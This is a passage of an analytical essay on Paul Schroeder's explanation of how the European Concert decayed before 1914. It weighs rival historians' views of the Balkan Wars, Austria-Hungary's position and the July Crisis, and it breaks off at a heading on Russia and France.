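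Governments afterwards became more afraid of losing an ally than of what the ally might do. Schroeder writes that France gave Russia its "blank check" in 1912 and confirmed it repeatedly, because France would do nothing to endanger the alliance. He considers this understandable but says it broke a cardinal rule of crisis management, that a power must be prepared to restrain its allies as well as its opponents.

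### Was the Concert already dead?

One way to check the date of the decline is to count conferences. Lascurettes lists 26 congresses and conferences that historians widely recognise as part of the Concert. Grouped by the year in which they began, they look like this:

| Period | Meetings | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1814–1852 | 12 | about 3 years |
| 1853–1856 (Crimean War) | 3 | about 1 year |
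| 1857–1885 | 9 | about 3 years |
| 1886–1914 | 2 | about 15 years |

The powers met as often in the three decades after the Crimean War as they had before it, and less often after 1885. The meetings in Madrid in 1880, Berlin in 1884–85 and Algeciras in 1906 also dealt with Africa, so none of the meetings on this list between 1878 and 1912 was about a European territory. The count is rough. For example, it leaves out the talks that ambassadors held in Constantinople over Egypt in 1882 and over Bulgaria in 1885, and it doesn't separate conferences that settled something from those that failed. But it fits poorly with the idea that the whole practice ended in 1856, and rather well with Schroeder's later emphasis on the years from 1890.

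Smith (2024), in *Until the Music Stopped*, goes further and argues that the Congress of Berlin in 1878 founded a "Second Concert" of seven members, including the Ottoman Empire, whose supreme principle was the territorial integrity of each member. The congress itself is good evidence for this view. Russia had just beaten the Ottomans and imposed a treaty that created a very large Bulgaria. When the other powers objected, Russia took the treaty to Berlin, where the congress reduced Bulgaria's size. Russia's restraint was partly forced, however, because Britain had sent a fleet and was threatening war.

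Smith also searched British and Austrian newspapers for the phrase "Concert of Europe" and its German equivalent. Their use rose steeply around 1878 and again around 1908, and stayed above its pre-1878 level in between. Smith accepts that this does not prove the Concert had any influence, so he examines the crises over Egypt in 1881–82 and Bulgaria in 1885–87 to show that its principles affected the outcome. Egypt is an awkward case for him because the principles did little there to protect a weaker member. Britain occupied the country in 1882 and stayed, while the sultan remained its sovereign only in law.

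In Smith's account, the Second Concert ended when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908. The congress of 1878 had allowed Austria-Hungary to occupy and govern the province, which still formally belonged to the sultan. The Austrian and Russian foreign ministers had discussed a private bargain in which Russia would accept the annexation and Austria-Hungary would support opening the Straits to Russian warships. Austria-Hungary acted before Russia had secured what it wanted in return. Russia called for a conference, but Austria-Hungary would attend only if the other powers agreed in advance to approve the annexation. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan in 1905, did so.

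The annexation broke the rule against unilateral change, and Russia's retreat was the kind of humiliation that Schroeder condemned in his account of 1856. Yet he left the annexation off his own list of the acts that ruined the system, mentioning it only among the charges that other historians bring against Germany and Austria-Hungary. He listed instead the collapse of Austro-Russian cooperation over Macedonia in 1906–07 and the British policy that followed. He had a reason to look earlier, since Austria-Hungary and Russia had been managing Macedonia's troubles together for about a decade. But the annexation meets his own test, and omitting it makes his list look less even-handed than his argument requires.

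### High Imperialism

From about 1890, in the period Schroeder calls High Imperialism, the powers competed much more intensely for colonies and spheres of influence. In *Prudence vs Recklessness* he insists that they did not go to war over colonies, since the main colonial rivals (Britain, France, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States) all ended up on the same side. The most dangerous rivalry was among Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia over eastern and south-eastern Europe. He asks which practices and assumptions the competition for colonies made "common, accepted, and legitimate".

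Schroeder's first examples come from far outside Europe. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, an outpost on the upper Nile. In the same year the United States took the Philippines from Spain. Britain fought and annexed the two Boer republics of southern Africa between 1899 and 1902. Russia moved into Manchuria, and Japan attacked Russia in 1904. In each case a power took what it could, and the others responded according to their own interests.

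The same approach to diplomacy included compensation, the principle that a gain for one power entitled its rivals to an equal gain, taken from somebody else. In 1904 France agreed not to obstruct Britain in Egypt, and Britain agreed not to obstruct France in Morocco. In 1907 Britain and Russia divided Persia into spheres of influence without consulting the Persians. When France moved to take over Morocco in 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir, demanded compensation and received part of the French Congo. Eighteenth-century ministers had partitioned Poland on the same principle.

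In *Stealing Horses to Great Applause*, Schroeder used an old Spanish adage to describe colonial plunder: stealing a horse is still theft, but the neighbours cheer. A related English proverb, that one man may steal a horse while another may not look over a hedge, describes the double standard. Britain and France could make large gains with their partners' approval. Austria-Hungary, which had almost no overseas empire, could hope to gain only in the Balkans, where any move it made alarmed Russia.

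These habits probably returned to Europe through the Ottoman Empire, which lay on the border between Europe and the colonial world. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the powers had admitted the sultan to the Concert and promised to respect his empire's independence and territory. But they had also grown used to treating his provinces as they treated Africa, as land whose future two or three of them could settle by private letter.

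One objection to Schroeder's argument is that seizing land overseas evidently did not corrupt European diplomacy in the decades when the Concert was working best, though France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and Britain conquered much of India in that period. The argument therefore depends on something that changed after 1890, and the best candidate is the connection between colonial bargains and European alignments. The agreements of 1904 and 1907 settled quarrels in Africa and Asia, but they also placed Britain beside France and Russia in Europe. In the 1830s, France and Britain had no comparable reason to welcome each other's conquests.

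No one can directly observe whether ministers carried habits of mind from Persia to Macedonia, and they might have behaved ruthlessly in the Balkans simply because the Ottoman collapse gave them the opportunity. The chain of events is easier to document. France's move into Morocco led Italy to claim its own share of North Africa, Italy's attack on the Ottomans exposed their weakness, and the Balkan states then attacked them too. This sequence ties empire to the European crisis more closely than Schroeder's own formula suggests.

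### Libya, the Balkan League and the First Balkan War

On 28 September 1911 Italy gave the Ottoman government twenty-four hours to agree to an Italian occupation of Libya. The Ottoman reply was conciliatory, but Italy declared war the next day. By November it had announced the annexation of the whole country, although its troops held little more than some coastal towns. In the spring of 1912 Italy extended the war to the eastern Mediterranean, shelling the forts at the Dardanelles and occupying Rhodes and the neighbouring islands. The Ottomans closed the Straits for several weeks, which stopped Russia's grain exports.

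Italy broke both the rule that no power should change the settlement on its own and the promise of 1856. It would have defended itself by saying that Italian governments since 1887 had obtained the consent of every other great power, one at a time, to their ambitions in Libya. The powers handled colonies this way. Under the older rule, they would have had to consider the question together, and someone might have asked how a defeat in Libya would affect the sultan's position in the Balkans.

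In March 1912, while that war was still going on, Serbia and Bulgaria signed an alliance that Russia had encouraged. A secret annex provided for dividing Ottoman Macedonia and named the tsar as arbiter if the two could not agree. Greece and Montenegro joined over the following months. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped that the Balkan League would block Austria-Hungary and do as Russia told it. When Poincaré, then the French prime minister, saw the text in St Petersburg in August, he told Sazonov that it was an agreement for war, but France kept its doubts private.

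Sazonov violated the rule of joint decision by binding four reckless Balkan states to Russia behind the backs of the other powers, at the expense of one of them, and in a region where they had claimed a joint say since 1856. He might have defended this as the old practice of grouping, with Russia as the cautious patron, but it also failed to control the four states. On 8 October 1912 Austria-Hungary and Russia warned them, on behalf of all the powers, that no change in the region's borders would be permitted. Montenegro declared war on the Ottoman Empire the same day, and the other three followed within a fortnight.

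The League won so quickly that by early November the Ottomans had lost nearly all their European territory and were defending a line about twenty miles from Constantinople. The powers dropped their warning about borders. In December, according to Schroeder, Britain agreed with Germany to postpone any intervention by the Concert until the warring states had fought it out. He includes this on his list because the Concert's members were supposed to take up a dangerous quarrel at once. When the Dutch invaded Belgium in 1831, the London conference took only four days to put limits on the French army that marched against the Dutch.

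The Libyan war is the clearest of these three cases, and the Anglo-German agreement of December 1912 is the most doubtful. An armistice was already in force, although fighting resumed in February. Britain and Germany belonged to opposite camps, and each was trying to keep its own side out of the war. A joint attempt to impose terms would have required Austria-Hungary and Russia to agree on them when both had called up or retained extra troops. One could reasonably describe the agreement as the Concert working in reduced form.

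### Evidence that the Concert survived

Many historians now see more cooperation in these years than Schroeder did. The Dutch historian Beatrice de Graaf argues that cooperative practices kept spreading until 1914. In *Peace and Conflict in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)*, de Graaf, Basabe and Hansen place the Concert among the collaborative institutions that developed during the nineteenth century and helped to contain violent conflict. *The Power of Peace* also describes a dramatic increase in congresses and conferences over the century.

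International cooperation did grow. Governments set up an international commission for the Danube in 1856, a telegraph union in 1865 and a postal union in 1874, and they met at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 to agree on laws of war and the arbitration of disputes. Officials of rival states could work together every day, but their governments could still plan to invade one another. None of these arrangements required a great power to give up something it badly wanted, which is what the tsar had done in 1821–23. The powers also cooperated as imperialists, as when eight of them sent troops to China in 1900 to put down the Boxer rising. More cooperation of that sort is compatible with Schroeder's argument and may even support it.

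In his chapter in *An Improbable War?*, Schulz asks whether norms mattered in nineteenth-century international relations, a question Schroeder also addresses. He uses Levy's figures on wars to show how peaceful the century was, and compares how often each power broke the Concert's rules by acting alone. His long book on the Concert from 1815 to 1860 also examines norms and treats the Concert as a kind of security council. Wetzel, who reviewed the book, describes a section on how the powers refined the norms of Concert discourse and managed change. The book's account extends well past the Crimean War, to the creation of the Kingdom of Italy.

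Schulz thinks the Concert lasted until 1914, so his admissions about its failures carry some weight. As Lascurettes observes, he concedes that it failed to prevent three wars between great powers, could not control the Polish, Italian and German national movements, and did not keep the scramble for colonies from affecting politics in Europe. The subtitle of Schulz's chapter refers to both progress and decline in a "culture of peace".

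The best single piece of evidence that the restraints survived is the London conference of ambassadors, which met from 17 December 1912 until August 1913. Grey chaired it, and the ambassadors of the other five powers attended. The most dangerous question was whether Serbia could keep the Adriatic coast its army had conquered. Austria-Hungary was determined to prevent this, and Russia had at first supported the Serbs. The ambassadors agreed to create an independent Albania, which denied Serbia the coast, and Russia accepted the result. They also assigned the town of Scutari to Albania, although a Montenegrin army was besieging it. When the siege continued, several of the powers sent warships to blockade the Montenegrin coast in April 1913. Montenegro captured the town later that month, but its king gave it up in May after Austria-Hungary threatened to drive him out by force.

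Russia gave up something it wanted in this case, and so did Austria-Hungary, whose leaders disliked nearly everything about Serbia's growth. By Schroeder's own criterion of real sacrifice, the conference is evidence against the view that the rules had gone. But the ambassadors' part in keeping the peace is open to question. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, John Röhl argues that the powers came much closer to general war that winter than most accounts allow. Germany had already decided to back Austria-Hungary if it found itself at war with Russia over Serbia. Röhl thinks the threat of British intervention deterred the Germans at the last minute, on 8 December, nine days before the ambassadors first met. He blames Germany much more than Schroeder does, but if he is right about the sequence, fear of British intervention kept the peace and the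 conference only settled the remaining details.

The conference was also slow, and it lost control of much of what it had decided. The French foreign minister complained of waiting a fortnight for the powers to agree on a message and another for the Balkan states to answer it. In June 1913 Bulgaria attacked its former allies and lost. The Ottomans used the opportunity to retake Adrianople, which they had given up in a treaty signed in London a few weeks earlier, and the powers protested but did nothing. The Balkan states then made their own peace at Bucharest in August. The powers could not agree to revise this treaty among four small states and Romania, although in 1878 they had required Russia, a victorious great power, to submit its treaty to a congress.

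That autumn Serbian troops were still inside the borders the ambassadors had drawn for Albania. In October Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw them and threatened "appropriate measures" if it did not. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, records that Berlin promised its full support on the same day and that Serbia backed down immediately. Austria-Hungary had demanded only what the London conference had already decided, but it succeeded by acting without the other members, after months of joint diplomacy had produced very little.

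## Why, in Schroeder's account, did the system destroy itself?

Schroeder wrote "World War I as Galloping Gertie" (1972) as a reply to the historian Joachim Remak's "1914—The Third Balkan War," published a year earlier. Remak was arguing against Fritz Fischer, a German historian who in 1961 had traced the war to a German bid for world power. Remak thought this approach neglected Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose quarrel began the fighting. In his view, the war started as a third Balkan war between those two countries and spread because governments took the kind of gamble that had worked before.

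Later historians have kept much of this explanation. Williamson, in *The Origins of WWI*, also argues that the war began in eastern Europe, where Serbia, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany each decided that war, or the risk of it, was acceptable. He adds that the Balkan Wars had made leaders there more assertive and less cautious.

Schroeder agreed that the Austro-Serbian quarrel was central, but he thought historians needed to explain why a general war had not come earlier, rather than why it came at all. Given how the powers had behaved since 1890, he considered such a war a normal result. He held this view for the rest of his career and put it most briefly in *International politics, peace, and war*: "Wars sometimes just happen; peace is always caused."

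Austria-Hungary had resisted earlier calls for war. Conrad, its chief of staff, had urged preventive wars against Serbia or Italy for years, and the emperor dismissed him for it late in 1911, though he was back in office a year later. Germany had also passed up better opportunities for war than 1914. In 1905 Russia was losing a war to Japan and had a revolution at home, so Germany could have fought France with little to fear in the east.

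But the question alone doesn't favour Schroeder's answer. Suppose that each of the five main crises between 1905 and 1913 (two over Morocco, then Bosnia, the winter of the First Balkan War, and Albania) carried a one-in-six risk of general war. Europe would have had about a 40 per cent chance of getting through all five. A sixth crisis could then have led to war without any change in the system, which is roughly what Remak believed. And if fear of Britain kept the peace in December 1912, as Röhl argued on the Cambridge Blog, we need to explain why deterrence failed in 1914. To improve on these answers, Schroeder had to show that the danger was growing and that the system itself was the cause.

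### The bridge

Galloping Gertie was the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the third longest suspension bridge in the world when it opened in 1940. Its deck heaved up and down in ordinary winds. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Hammer*, an article on the same danger in aircraft, notes that the bridge already had its nickname when it opened. Engineers tried to steady the deck with extra cables and hydraulic buffers. On 7 November, in a wind of about forty miles an hour, the deck began to twist as well, and within about an hour the middle of the bridge had fallen into the water.

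Engineers call this kind of motion flutter. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, and the altered airflow pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. Each swing therefore took more energy from the wind than the one before, although the wind was steady.

Schroeder argued that devices meant to keep a structure stable can, under enough stress, generate forces that wreck it. The bridge illustrates this fairly well. Its designers had stiffened the deck with solid steel girders along both sides, which caught the wind, where many earlier bridges had open trusses. The cables and buffers are weaker examples because they simply broke or stopped working.

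In Europe the main stabilising devices were the alliances. Each gave its members some security and some influence over their partners, and for years this helped to keep the peace. Schroeder argues that the same alliances later made ordinary rivalry much more dangerous, without any government having to want a general war. The comparison with a bridge is limited, because ministers could see at least some of what was happening and could have acted differently.

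### How tighter alliances increased the fear

The years after 1904 illustrate this process. Most of the steps below seemed defensive to the governments that took them.

| Step | Purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France settle their colonial disputes, 1904 | To end costly quarrels | Germany challenges France over Morocco to test the agreement |
| Germany's challenge over Morocco, 1905–06 | To separate Britain from France | British and French staff officers begin to plan together |
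| Germany's demand that Russia accept the annexation of Bosnia, 1909 | To support Austria-Hungary | Russia rearms, and its ministers resolve not to retreat like that again |
| Germany enlarges its army, 1913 | To offset the Ottoman defeat and Russia's recovery | France extends military service from two years to three |
| Russia plans a larger army and, with French loans, new railways to the west, 1913–14 | To bring help to France sooner | German generals fear that by about 1917 their war plan will no longer work |

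The first Moroccan crisis shows most clearly how an attempt to escape a danger could increase it. Germany wanted to prove to France that British friendship was worthless, but instead it strengthened that friendship. According to The Open University, the Germans now thought Britain was almost certain to join a future war. That prospect also made Italy a less reliable ally, because Italy could not defend its long coastline against the British navy. The Germans began to speak of their "encirclement", though their own policy had done much to cause it.

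The last step came in the spring of 1914, when Britain agreed to hold naval talks with Russia. The British government saw the talks as a modest favour to a partner it was afraid of losing. But a German agent in the Russian embassy in London was copying its correspondence for Berlin, so Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, knew about them. When Grey gave the House of Commons an evasive answer about the talks in June, Bethmann Hollweg concluded that he could no longer trust Grey's assurances. This was damaging because he had been counting on Britain to help restrain Russia in any new Balkan crisis.

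A general spiral of fear is still an incomplete explanation. 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* describes how the crises over Morocco and Bosnia set the Triple Entente against the older Triple Alliance, and also mentions the arms race, but adds that these developments did not necessarily make war inevitable. Relations between Britain and Germany improved after 1912, although they should have worsened if mutual fear had been driving everything. The two governments worked together during the Balkan Wars, the naval race slowed, and by June 1914 they had reached agreement on the railway that German investors were building to Baghdad.

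Schroeder's answer, which separates his argument from the usual story of an arms race, was that the improvement did nothing for Austria-Hungary. He thought the strain in Europe was building in Vienna, where the system was least able to bear it.

### Austria-Hungary as an essential actor

Schroeder regarded Austria-Hungary as an essential actor, a state that the whole system needed to survive as a great power. It had about fifty million people of some eleven nationalities, and no other state could easily have taken its place. It separated Germany from Russia, and it kept many small peoples from fighting over ethnically mixed territory or becoming clients of either neighbour. In 1848 the Czech historian František Palacký, who opposed German rule, wrote that Austria would have had to be created if it had not existed.

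The other governments counted on this. None of them had a plan for central Europe without the Habsburgs, and most would have been alarmed by one. Yet over about ten years they helped to weaken its position or watched while others did:

- **Serbia.** After a coup in 1903, a dynasty that leaned on Russia replaced one friendly to Vienna. When Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, Serbia found other buyers and equipped its army with French guns, paid for with French loans.
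- **The Balkan League.** The alliance that Russia sponsored in 1912 left Austria-Hungary with a much larger Serbia on its border.
- **Romania.** It had been a secret ally of Austria-Hungary since 1883. In 1913–14 Russia and France set about winning it over. In June 1914 the tsar visited its Black Sea coast, and his foreign minister, Sazonov, took a drive with the Romanian prime minister across the border into Transylvania, a Hungarian province with a large Romanian population.
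- **Italy.** Though formally an ally, it wanted the Italian-speaking districts that Austria still held.

France lent Serbia money because the loans were profitable and Serbia was a useful client. Russia wanted allies in the Balkans. Each policy made sense to the government pursuing it, and each government could assume that Austria-Hungary would accept one more loss or that Germany would make it do so. All the powers benefited from Austria-Hungary's existence but were unwilling to make sacrifices to preserve it. The Concert had once shared that burden among its members by guaranteeing each one's status and vital interests.

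Perry Anderson, who discusses Schroeder in *Disputing Disaster* (2024), says that no actor in the system "gave any thought" to what the "deletion" of the Habsburg monarchy would lead to. Kirkus Reviews, which quotes Anderson, takes Schroeder to argue that the major powers openly wanted to bring the empire down, which is a stronger claim than Schroeder made. Serbian nationalists did want to break up the empire, and some Russians would have been glad to see it go. But in western Europe Schroeder found indifference, an attitude he summed up in *Prudence vs Recklessness* as "Not our problem."

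Leaders in Vienna concluded from the way the last crises had ended that threats worked. Their ultimatum over Albania in October 1913 had achieved in days what eight months of talks in London had not. *The First World War* describes this as a humiliation from Belgrade's point of view. Schroeder compared the Central Powers in 1914 to two men losing at poker in a Wild West saloon who are convinced that the game is rigged, so they kick over the table and draw their pistols rather than let it go on. He did not excuse them, and agreed that no game can continue after a move like that. But he thought the other players might by then have been following the same principles.

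Before the murder at Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary's leaders had not quite concluded that only force was left. On 24 June 1914 Franz von Matscheko, an official in the foreign ministry, completed a memorandum on the Balkans. He was gloomy about French and Russian policy, and he proposed making Romania declare its position openly or, failing that, seeking an alliance with Bulgaria. He did not propose war. After the assassination on 28 June his colleagues revised the memorandum, and Hoyos carried it to Berlin. The first version supports Schroeder's claim that Austria-Hungary tried nearly everything else first. It also shows that the country's leaders still believed in diplomacy four days before the assassination, so the decay of the system alone cannot have convinced them to resort to force.

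Austria-Hungary's leaders had also done much to damage their own position. The annexation of Bosnia turned Russia from a difficult partner into an enemy, and the livestock embargo pushed Serbia towards France. According to History Today's review of *Disputing Disaster*, Anderson sees Austria-Hungary's decision to abandon a system that had served it well since 1815 as confirming the collapse of the Concert. In Schroeder's account, the system had stopped serving Austria-Hungary some years before. Which account is more convincing depends largely on how one judges the London conference, which did keep Serbia from gaining access to the sea.

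### The contradiction in German world policy

Germany was the one power with a strong interest in keeping Austria-Hungary alive, but Schroeder thought its policy was self-defeating. From 1897 the German government pursued *Weltpolitik*, or world policy, seeking colonies, markets and a battle fleet that Britain would have to respect. But Germany lay between France and Russia, so it could pursue ambitions overseas only if Europe remained quiet. That required good relations with either Britain or Russia and a healthy ally in Austria-Hungary. World policy undermined these conditions. The fleet and the quarrels over Morocco helped to drive Britain towards France and Russia, and Germany gained very little overseas in return.

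As Germany lost other friends, it came to depend more on Austria-Hungary, but it did not treat its ally accordingly. German firms competed with Austrian ones for Balkan trade. In August 1913, when Vienna wanted the great powers to revise the Treaty of Bucharest, which had enlarged Serbia again, Wilhelm II publicly congratulated the king of Romania on the treaty. Vienna could not be sure in advance that Germany would support it in a crisis. So when Berlin offered support in July 1914, Austrian ministers had a reason to use it before the Germans changed their minds.

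Schroeder concedes a lot here to the historians who blame Germany. If Germany largely isolated itself, a faulty system can hardly have forced the fear of encirclement on its leaders. Schroeder could still say that Germany's rivals were unwise to respond by putting pressure on its weakest point, Austria-Hungary. A great power with only one dependable ally will take large risks to keep it, and the Entente governments had every reason to know this.

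### Britain and someone else's problem

Schroeder expected more of Britain than of France or Russia because Britain had once helped to support Austria-Hungary. In 1887 Lord Salisbury's government joined Austria-Hungary and Italy in the Mediterranean Agreements, which loosely committed all three to upholding the Ottoman Empire against Russian pressure. The agreements lapsed in the 1890s, as Britain came to rely on Egypt instead of the Straits to protect its route to India. After the 1907 agreement with Russia, British ministers also had a reason to avoid offending Russia over the Balkans. Austria-Hungary had stopped being useful to Britain, and ministers left its troubles to Germany, though nobody in London set out to harm it.

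According to Verso Books' summary, Schroeder believed that preserving the balance of power meant preserving all its essential actors, even a "tottering" Austria-Hungary, and that the British in particular failed to recognise this. In *Prudence vs Recklessness*, he called the comparison of national guilt a cul-de-sac, although readers have sometimes taken him to be shifting the guilt for the war from Germany to Britain. He was asking how a policy affected the system, which a government can badly damage through behaviour that most people would consider normal and even decent.

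Grey's defenders can point to the London conference, which opened in the winter of 1912–13. Grey would hardly have spent eight months on the details of Albania if he had thought Austria's fate was no concern of Britain's. They can also say that he had little choice. Britain had a small army and no means of intervening on the Danube, and it might have lost Russia's goodwill in Persia and on the Indian frontier if it had openly supported Vienna.

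The crisis of 1821–23 is a fair comparison. Castlereagh had no army near the Danube either, but he helped the tsar get something without fighting. Grey did something similar for Austria-Hungary over the Serbian port, so Schroeder's charge is too sweeping when applied to that winter. The charge is fairer for the following autumn, when the other powers left Austria-Hungary to enforce their Albanian settlement alone and seemed not to worry about what it might learn from doing so.

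### Schroeder's change of mind on the balance of power

The historian Marc Trachtenberg noticed that Schroeder's view of what the Entente had done wrong changed. In 1972 Schroeder faulted its governments for having no real balance-of-power policy, but in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) he condemned balance-of-power policies as such and treated the peace after 1815 as the result of giving them up.

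Part of the change is in terminology. In the article, a real balance-of-power policy meant caring whether every essential member survived, including members of the opposing alliance. By the 1990s Schroeder called something very like this "political equilibrium" and used "balance of power" to mean setting strength against strength. The Entente governments did a lot of this before 1914, and he disapproved of their conduct in both works.

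The two positions still lead to different advice. If Grey had wanted to follow Schroeder in 1912, when Russia was sponsoring the Balkan League, the 1972 article might have led him to lean towards Austria-Hungary, as Salisbury had, until Russia felt the resistance and held back. The model in the 1994 book is Castlereagh, who stayed close to Russia and used the friendship to restrain it. The first course risked losing Russia's friendship, while the second required Russia to care what its partners thought. Grey stayed close to Russia but did not use the friendship to restrain it, because he was afraid of losing that friendship.

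Schroeder's explanation of the breakdown also shifted. He used the bridge analogy to describe stabilising devices that turned destructive under strain, which can happen even when every government keeps its promises. In his later work on imperialism, he stressed that the powers had broken the rules and then grown used to breaking them. Both explanations can be true, since governments that no longer trust common rules will cling harder to their allies, but a historian could accept one and doubt the other. The first has better documentary support, because ministers often wrote that they feared losing an ally and very rarely that they had grown used to breaking the rules in Africa.

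### Was Austria-Hungary collapsing anyway?

If Austria-Hungary was falling apart from within, foreign governments could hardly have saved it, and their neglect explains much less. The historian Geoffrey Wawro makes the monarchy look close to hopeless in *A Mad Catastrophe*. With enemies on every border and secessionist movements at home, it needed one of the strongest armies in Europe, but the Hungarians made sure it did not have one. The government in Budapest feared that Vienna might one day use the common army to reconquer Hungary. Wawro says this fear was not paranoid, given the views of Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne.

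Recruitment figures support Schroeder's view of the Austro-Hungarian army. The yearly intake stayed at about 103,000 from 1889 until 1912, while the population grew by roughly a quarter and the other powers expanded their forces. The parliament in Vienna was also working badly. Czech and German deputies blocked so much business that the prime minister suspended it in March 1914 and governed by decree.

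Schroeder regarded the threat to the Habsburg monarchy as mainly international. The history of its national movements gives this view considerable support. Before the war most Czech, Polish and Croat politicians wanted more power within the monarchy, and few were working for independence. Vienna was most afraid of the Serb, Romanian and Italian movements, each of which had a national state just across the border. How dangerous these movements became depended on what those states did, and that depended a good deal on their great-power patrons. The monarchy's internal problem was therefore partly a problem of foreign policy.

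The Habsburg monarchy had also survived worse crises. In 1848–49 it faced revolution in Vienna, a war in Italy and a Hungarian army fighting for independence, and it recovered partly because the tsar sent troops. From 1914 its badly equipped army fought for more than four years, with enormous losses, and the state broke up only in the last weeks of the war. It probably would not have lasted that long if it had already been about to collapse from internal causes in 1914.

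A system that could keep only healthy members would not have been worth much. The Concert had treated Prussia as an equal despite its weakness and had propped up the Ottoman Empire for decades. Weakness at home also helps to explain why foreign setbacks alarmed Vienna. A secure state can adjust to losing an ally like Romania, but Austria-Hungary's leaders thought that each visible defeat encouraged the next national movement.

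The reply has less force against problems Hungary created itself. The Hungarian government restricted schooling in other languages and kept most of its Romanians and Slovaks from voting. István Tisza, its prime minister, negotiated with the leaders of the Romanian minority in 1913–14, offered them little, and failed. No conference in London could have changed Hungarian electoral law. Foreign support would have given the monarchy time, and its politicians might well have wasted it, but Schroeder's case requires only that leaders who expected more time would have been less willing to gamble on a war.

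## Did any power act to preserve the system in July 1914?

Schroeder judged each important decision of July 1914, and of the previous quarter of a century, by asking whether anyone could defend it as a legitimate way to play the game, and whether the system could continue if every power made a habit of acting like this. He meant this test to replace the question of whether governments' aims were aggressive or defensive. It rested on his assumption that Europe could stay tolerably peaceful only if states pursuing their own ends also acted as members of a civil association and maintained its rules.

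Schroeder thought historians already used this test without spelling it out. Those who blame the Central Powers call the ultimatum to Serbia dishonest, bullying or bellicose. He replied that these words may be deserved but do not explain why the ultimatum was unacceptable. In his view, it broke the rule that a great power may not seek a pretext for war by making demands it hopes a small neighbour will reject, especially a neighbour under a rival's protection. No government can do this and expect the others to keep taking part in the system. Schroeder agreed with the rule and asked historians to apply the same reasoning to the other powers.

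The test resembles that of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could want the principle behind an action to become a law for everybody. It has the same well-known difficulty, which is that the answer depends on how one describes the action. Austria-Hungary could have said that a great power may use force against a neighbour whose officers helped to kill the heir to its throne. Russia could have said that a great power may protect a small state from conquest. A system could survive for a long time under either rule. To condemn either government, a historian must also consider what its leaders wanted or knew, as Schroeder did when he mentioned demands that Vienna hoped Serbia would reject. The test therefore cannot settle the old argument about motives, but it lets historians ask the same question about all six governments.

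### Austria-Hungary and Germany

Schroeder accepted that the Central Powers did not act to preserve the system, and the documents leave little doubt about this. Kronenbitter (2017), in *Austria-Hungary's Decision for War in 1914*, concludes that Austria-Hungary followed its own agenda, deliberately brought about a war with Serbia and consciously risked a European one. Its leaders did not need Germany to push them. He quotes Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, a former Austro-Hungarian diplomat, who wrote afterwards, "We have started the war, not the Germans and even less the Entente".

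Austria-Hungary also had a case it could have taken to the other powers, but it made its demands before presenting its evidence, which a government that wanted the Concert's help would not have done. Berchtold's foreign ministry sent an official, Friedrich von Wiesner, to examine the evidence in Sarajevo. On 13 July he reported that three of the conspirators had got their weapons in Serbia and that two Serbian officials were responsible, though he did not accuse the Serbian government. The ministry did not have its dossier for the other governments ready until 25 July, the day the ultimatum expired.

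Otte, in *Postponing the Evil Day*, an article on British policy, writes that Vienna escalated the crisis "with intent" and Berlin "with recklessness". Germany's particular failure was to stop restraining its ally. At the end of June its ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, was still advising the Austrians to be careful. Wilhelm II wrote in the margin of Tschirschky's report: "The Serbs must be disposed of, and that right soon!" (quoted in *July Crisis*, Reviews in History). Otte largely dismisses such remarks as outbursts. But by 4 July Tschirschky had changed his advice and was telling the Austrians to act immediately.

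The change mattered because German caution had restrained Austria-Hungary before. In Kronenbitter's account, Germany's reluctance to back military action in the winter of 1912–13 probably made Austria-Hungary seek an agreement with the tsar. In 1914 German support seemed reliable, which made the risk of fighting Russia look much more acceptable in Vienna.

Schroeder condemned the Central Powers, but suggested that the principles they acted on might already have been the prevailing ones. The best precedent is Italy's attack on the Ottoman Empire in 1911, which no other power stopped. Berchtold's later defence of himself also fits this suggestion, since it relied on an eighteenth-century standard. Kronenbitter relates that Berchtold compared his treatment of Serbia with Frederick the Great's invasion of Saxony at the start of the Seven Years War, and thought Austria-Hungary had been rather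 considerate.

But the Ottomans had no great power ready to fight for them in 1911, while everyone in 1914 knew that Serbia might have one. The precedent permitted attacks only on states with no great power to defend them, and Vienna needed a broader rule. The ministers in Vienna also hid what they were doing and wrote their demands so that a refusal would justify war. They would have had less need of a pretext if they had believed they were acting within the accepted rules. They probably knew that other governments would regard a plain attack on Serbia as a violation, and thought they could get away with it.

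### Serbia

Schroeder judged Serbia most harshly. In *As origens da Grande Guerra*, a review of the posthumous collection, Parker (2025) quotes him as calling it "the most reckless and irresponsible" of the states involved and the most hostile to the existence of the international system. Schroeder pointed out that Serbia owed its existence partly to the powers, which had recognised it and more than once saved it from military disaster. In 1885, for example, Austria-Hungary stopped a victorious Bulgarian army. Yet Serbia claimed large parts of Austro-Hungarian territory in its propaganda and schools, openly encouraged revolutionary movements there and secretly supported terrorism. He asked whether anyone could suggest a principle that would justify this.

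In March 1909, at the end of the Bosnian crisis, Serbia had also promised to live with Austria-Hungary as a good neighbour, in words the powers had agreed with Vienna. Two days after the murders, when an Austro-Hungarian diplomat asked what the Serbian police were doing about the plot, a senior official in Belgrade answered that the matter did not concern them. The prime minister, Nikola Pašić, was on bad terms with the officers of the Black Hand and might have faced a coup if he had arrested them, which explains his inaction. But other states could not be expected to live beside a government that did not take responsibility for its own officers.

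The Serbian reply of 25 July is harder to reconcile with Schroeder's verdict. Serbia refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal investigation on its territory and hedged on some other points, but it offered to submit the dispute to the international court at The Hague or to the powers that had drawn up the declaration of 1909. Austria-Hungary's minister left Belgrade within an hour of receiving the reply. The state Schroeder considered most hostile to the system was the first to appeal to it in writing. Serbia was weak and stood to gain a great deal from outside judgement, so the offer is poor evidence of its principles, but it still easily counts as an act to preserve the system.

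### Russia, France and the duty to restrain allies

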